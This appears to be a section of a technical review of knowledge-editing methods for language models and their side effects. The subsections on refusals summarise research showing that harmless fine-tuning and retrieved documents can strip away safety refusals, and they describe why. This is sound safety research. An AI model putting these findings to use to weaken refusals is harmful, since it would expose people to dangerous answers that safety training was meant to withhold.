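Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for one set of weights whose removal would undo many unrelated edits, including ordinary ones. They trained a mask that sets 4.5% to 15.3% of an edited matrix to zero, depending on the model and editor. The same mask made the old answer more probable than the new one for 68% to 82% of ROME and MEMIT edits it had not been trained on. Applying the mask before editing cut edit success from 98% to 38%. The mask makes some models worse at language modelling. In a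 3-billion-parameter Llama model, perplexity was 9.5 before editing, 10.8 after MEMIT edits, and 12.5 after the mask was applied to the edited model.

Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits suppress old facts without erasing them, by producing a signal so strong that attention in later layers concentrates on it. This agrees with Xie and colleagues' finding that a hint can bring the old answer back. Holmov and colleagues' result also implies that unrelated edits depend on some of the same weights. This overlap makes it more plausible that the side effects of thousands of harmless edits would add up instead of cancelling out, but the study did not test whether those weights also affect refusals or other behaviour.

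## Do other ways of updating facts have fewer side effects?

A developer can also update a model's facts by ordinary fine-tuning, by keeping the new facts in a memory beside the weights, or by putting them in the prompt. At their best, all three record more facts than ROME or MEMIT and do less damage to a model's abilities. Their effect on safety is less clear. Researchers have found that models refuse less often after fine-tuning and when the prompt contains retrieved text. But the fine-tuning data were general instructions and the retrieved text came from Wikipedia, so neither test involved fact updates.

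### Fine-tuning in the ordinary way

*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that editing researchers, who usually treat fine-tuning as a weak baseline, had been running it badly. They trained the model on one fact until it had memorised it, then moved on to the next without going back. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole set several times and averages each update over a small batch of examples.

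Yang and colleagues compared training on one fact at a time with making repeated passes over the whole set, using the chat version of Llama 3 (8B) and 1,000 ZsRE facts. After training on one fact at a time, the model got 96% of the last fifth of the facts right but only 51% of the first fifth. Repeated passes raised edit success from 75% to almost 100%, but the average score on five general tasks was still only 39%, compared with 57% before editing. Larger batches and a better choice of weights recovered most of this loss. To choose the weights, the researchers trained 160 parts of the model separately and settled on the second feed-forward matrix of layer 22.

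The table compares the resulting editor, LocFT-BF, with others on the same model after each had edited 3,000 ZsRE facts. The model had to write its answers unaided, which is stricter than the field's usual scoring.

| Editor | Edit success | Reworded questions | General abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no data | no data | 57.3% |
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7% |
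| UltraEdit | 34.9% | 22.7% | 55.9% |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0% |

The advantage was larger on Mistral-7B, where AlphaEdit wrote 3% of the facts and severely damaged the model. LocFT-BF wrote 99% of them, and the model's general abilities fell by two points. LocFT-BF also wrote 100,000 facts into a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with 99.8% success, and the general score fell from 64.8% to 62.5%. On smaller models edited with UltraEdit, general scores fell sharply after 20,000 edits. UltraEdit's designers had not tested general scores beyond that point.

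The comparison favours LocFT-BF in one respect, because it trains on all the facts together, whereas most of the other methods were built to receive them in sequence. To add facts later, a developer would have to keep the old ones and retrain on the whole collection. Yang and colleagues consider this practical because training takes less than a second per fact.

They also did not score answers about neighbouring facts, which can change while general scores stay steady. The new facts did not always carry over to other prompts. On CounterFact, where the second prompt puts irrelevant text before the question, success fell to 33% for Llama 3 and 12% for Qwen2.5-7B. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports a similar weakness in constrained fine-tuning. Targeted edits carried over to paraphrases much better, though both methods left general abilities intact.

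Fine-tuning has a clearer advantage when a model must reason from the new fact. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, tested this on Qwen3-32B with plausible updates, such as a new chief executive. AlphaEdit wrote 96.5% of the facts into the model, but the model then answered only 4.3% of the questions that built on them, such as one about the slogan of the new executive's company. With plain fine-tuning, it answered 86.5%. The researchers' own method reached 93.8%. It gives one copy of the model a background story about the update and trains a second copy, which doesn't see the story, to give the same answers to such questions.

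On these plausible updates, plain fine-tuning also preserved neighbouring facts slightly better than AlphaEdit (88% against 86%). On a set of counterfactual edits, it did much worse than AlphaEdit (53% against 76%). The datasets differ in other ways, so the falsehood of the counterfactual edits may not be the reason for the change. Still, a developer who judged fine-tuning only by counterfactual benchmarks would underestimate it.

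### Refusals after harmless training

None of these fine-tuning results includes a test of refusals. A test would be useful because fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the data are harmless. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that this happened to GPT-3.5 Turbo and the chat version of Llama 2 after training on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. The loss of safety varied with the training settings and the kind of harm.

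Later work has found larger safety losses from less data. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained safe models on 100 harmless examples. The share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer rose from almost nothing to as much as 85.7%. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10% in a comparable test. Random examples, and those whose updates conflicted least with safety training, did about as much harm as the few unusual, high-conflict examples that earlier researchers had blamed.

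Guo and colleagues explain the difference by how sensitive each ability is to small changes in the weights. For N harmful requests, let gᵢ be the gradient of the log probability of refusing request i, that is, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise that probability fastest. They computed

F = (g₁g₁ᵀ + g₂g₂ᵀ + … + g_Ng_Nᵀ) / N

separately for each weight matrix. The largest eigenvalue of F measures how strongly refusals react to a change in the most sensitive direction. After the harmless training, it rose 11.2-fold in the second feed-forward matrix of the last layer. The corresponding figure for science questions rose only 1.2-fold.

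The model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. A signal for refusal built up through its layers, but a signal for compliance rose earlier and ended higher. A few safety examples restored refusals. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) suggests that refusals are fragile because they are much alike and depend little on the details of the request, which makes them easy to learn and easy to overwrite. One explanation in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. If so, fact updates could be risky training data because they teach short, direct answers.

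The evidence does not establish that updating facts by fine-tuning destroys refusals. Guo and colleagues' main analysis apparently used a model that they had themselves taught to refuse, and it may have been more fragile than a commercial one. They also found that LoRA reduced the early loss of refusals, although it protected them less as the amount of training data grew. This agrees with the one relevant result from fact training, in which Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' LoRA models still scored close to zero for harmful answers. Each of those models was taught a single fact, however, so the result may not extend to thousands of facts. Yang and colleagues recommend training a feed-forward matrix in one of the later layers, but Guo and colleagues found that refusals became most sensitive in the last few layers. It is unclear whether layer 22 of Llama 3, which is ten layers from the end, is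 far enough away to avoid damaging refusals.

Developers can reduce the risk. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which examined emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code, stopping after 8 steps instead of 40 preserved both the new skill and the model's good behaviour. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. However, the training data were harmful, and early stopping suits a skill better than a list of facts, because a partly learned fact isn't useful. *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025) uses safety examples to steer each update away from unsafe directions, which adds computation to each step. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports theoretical limits on how much safety such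 methods can preserve, and finds that the similarity of the data affects the trade-off.

A developer can also repair refusals after an update, but more training can undo the update. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports an extreme case in which LoRA training on unrelated common-sense questions cut the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2 from 93% to 50%. Training on a few refusal examples would probably do less harm, but the developer would have to retest the facts as well as the refusals.

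### Facts supplied in the prompt

When a system looks up new facts and puts them in the prompt, the difficulty is deciding when a stored fact is relevant. *Knowledge Updating?* (He, Song and Sun, 2025) proposes selective contextual reasoning (SCR). A search program finds the stored statements most similar to the question, and the model then picks the relevant one or replies that none is relevant. If it picks one, it answers with that statement in the prompt. Otherwise it answers exactly as it would have before any update.

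The researchers compared SCR with ten editors after applying all the updates in a dataset. The table shows some of the results for the chat version of Llama 3.1 (8B), where the updates were 839 false facts about well-known subjects. The retention column gives the share of previously correct answers to other questions, mostly about the same subjects, that were still correct after the updates.

| Method | Edited question | Reworded | Retention | Consequences |
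|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% | 7.9% |
| ROME | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 58.5% | 42.4% | 16.9% | 13.8% |
| WISE | 1.9% | 2.4% | 88.7% | 6.4% |
| GRACE | 95.4% | 0.1% | 98.4% | 8.0% |
| SCR | 92.4% | 83.6% | 98.0% | 35.3% |

SCR was the only method that did well in the first three columns. It still has side effects, because the model sometimes picks a fact unrelated to the question. It also depends on how well the model uses what it reads, and with the older Llama 2, SCR answered only 52% of the edited questions correctly. The scoring was lenient, accepting any answer that contained the right name within its first 30 tokens.

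A model may also keep giving its old answer when the prompt contains the new fact. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) describes a system that makes the first token of the old answer less likely whenever it finds a relevant update. Its separate relevance checker needed only 1,000 training examples. On ZsRE, the system correctly answered 95% of questions about edited facts and 95% of the reworded versions, and left 99.7% of unrelated answers unchanged.

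### Does retrieved text weaken refusals?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved documents added to its prompt, can change the model's behaviour even though it leaves the weights unchanged. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave unsafe answers markedly more often with the paragraphs. For Llama 3 (8B), the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

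About 95% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer, and with only those sets Llama 3 still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time, so dangerous paragraphs were not the main cause. Sometimes the models put harmless information to harmful use, for example by turning a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. They also added dangerous details from memory, although they were told to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that the models' safety training included nothing like a request to summarise sources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe answers changed least, rising from 0.3% to 0.7% with safe documents.

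In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated the possible causes by choosing the documents themselves. The table shows how often five models correctly answered 346 harmful questions, depending on what else was in the prompt.

| Model | No documents | Random | On topic, without the answer | Containing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 25.7% | 2.0% | 8.7% | 74.9% |
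| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 6.4% | 0.3% | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 26.0% | 0.9% | 18.8% | 90.7% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 10.4% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9% | 2.3% | 17.3% | 82.9% |

Random documents made the models safer, so a longer prompt is not enough to stop them from refusing. Part of that gain is not a real improvement in safety, because the models often gave as their only reason for declining that the documents lacked the answer. Documents on the topic that left out the answer had little effect on most models, but automated judges rated Qwen's answers harmful clearly more often with such documents than with none.

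These results are fairly reassuring for fact updates. A store of one-line statements about office-holders and company headquarters rarely contains the answer to a harmful question, and SCR adds nothing to the prompt when no statement is relevant. But An and colleagues found that even one document could noticeably change a model's safety, and neither study tested a store of short facts. Retrieval also makes the system only as reliable as its sources, as Anand's search test showed.

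### Memory beside the weights

GRACE and WISE keep new facts inside the model but apart from its original weights. GRACE stores pairs of vectors for one layer. Each key kᵢ is the hidden state that an edited question produced, and each value vᵢ is a replacement that leads to the new answer. If h is the hidden state for the current question, the layer's output is

- vᵢ, if the distance from h to kᵢ is less than a set radius
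- the ordinary output, otherwise.

A ROME edit affects every key that overlaps with the edited one. But with GRACE, a question outside the radius of every stored edit gets the same answer as before, and ten thousand more edits won't change that answer unless one of them is close to the question. This also applies to dangerous requests, so refusals should not change unless the system mistakes a request for an edited question.

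The drawback is that the new fact hardly carries over to other wordings of the question. In He and colleagues' tests, GRACE gave the new answer to 95% of the edited questions but to almost none of the reworded ones. Widening the radius to 15 brought little improvement, because rewording moves the hidden state too far. Even on the original questions, results vary between studies. Jung and colleagues found GRACE no better than the unedited model on ZsRE, and *ALOE* (2026) reports that GRACE retained its edits only on Llama 2. In both studies it failed on reworded questions.

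WISE trains a copy of one feed-forward matrix on the new facts and uses a router to choose between the copy and the original. Answers to unrelated questions are protected from the edit only when the router chooses the original. In Llama 2, it sent only about 30% of tokens to the right matrix.

*EngramEdit* uses a memory built into some new models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. These models look up a learned vector for each short word sequence in the text and combine it with their ordinary computation. Switching the memory off harms factual recall much more than reasoning about a given text, which suggests that the memory is a good place to put facts.

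The editor starts like ROME, by finding a change b to the memory's output that produces the new answer. It then has to divide b among the sequences that are active at the subject's name. Take the phrase "the employer of Alex", with the active sequences "of Alex" and "employer of Alex". In the simplest case the vectors add up, and the editor chooses changes u₁ and u₂ that minimise

‖u₁ + u₂ − b‖² + λ₁‖u₁‖² + λ₂‖u₂‖²

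where λ is larger for short and common sequences. With λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.1, the solution is u₁ = 0.09b and u₂ = 0.83b. A question about the mother of Alex shares only "of Alex" and therefore receives 9% of the planned change. A ROME key would be the same for both questions, since it ignores the relation. The drawback is that "Where does Alex work?" activates other sequences, so the editor first has the model write several versions of each statement and fits them all together.

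After 2,000 CounterFact edits to the model LongCat-Flash-Lite, edit success was 99.5% on the original prompts and 97.0% on reworded ones. The score on neighbouring subjects fell only from 86.8% to 85.2%. On questions that required several steps of reasoning with the edited facts, accuracy was nearly three times that of the next best editor. Over 92% of the new errors on unrelated questions occurred where the text activated a changed vector, as one would expect if the leaks run through shared sequences.

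The design also offers a kind of protection for refusals that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit lack, because a dangerous request that contains none of the edited sequences goes through an unchanged model. This protection may fail if the conversation mentions an edited name before the request. It may also fail because real memories save space by letting different sequences share storage, so an edit to one could alter another. The main experiments test facts and general abilities but not refusals, though refusal tests would be easy to add.

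### Half a million real changes

Most of these comparisons used a few thousand facts, many of them false. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, built a more realistic benchmark, WikiBigEdit, from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. It has 506,035 question-answer pairs in eight consecutive batches. Before being updated, five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters could not answer 82% of the questions.

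ROME, its corrected version and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates. The updates record real changes and additions, so a model can evidently collapse without learning falsehoods. WISE avoided collapse, but its accuracy fell back to that of the unedited model within 10,000 updates.

Retrieval did best by a wide margin. It was almost perfect on the stored questions, which the system could look up word for word, and it answered 79% of reworded ones correctly. It at most doubled answer time. It did poorly on questions that combine two updates, where the search found both facts only 10% of the time. Accuracy on older reworded questions also fell slightly as the store filled up.

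Among methods that add no time per answer, LoRA fine-tuning beat the specialised editors. It worked well for about 100,000 updates, but then accuracy fell until it was no better than before training, and sometimes worse on unrelated facts. Averaging the old and new weights after each batch, with one set weighted at 0.25, prevented most of the forgetting. Yang and colleagues found no such decline at 100,000 facts, probably because they trained on every fact repeatedly, whereas Thede and colleagues didn't return to earlier batches. A developer who fine-tunes therefore has to choose between retraining on a growing archive and accepting some loss of older facts. WikiBigEdit scores only factual answers, so it doesn't measure how either choice affects refusals.
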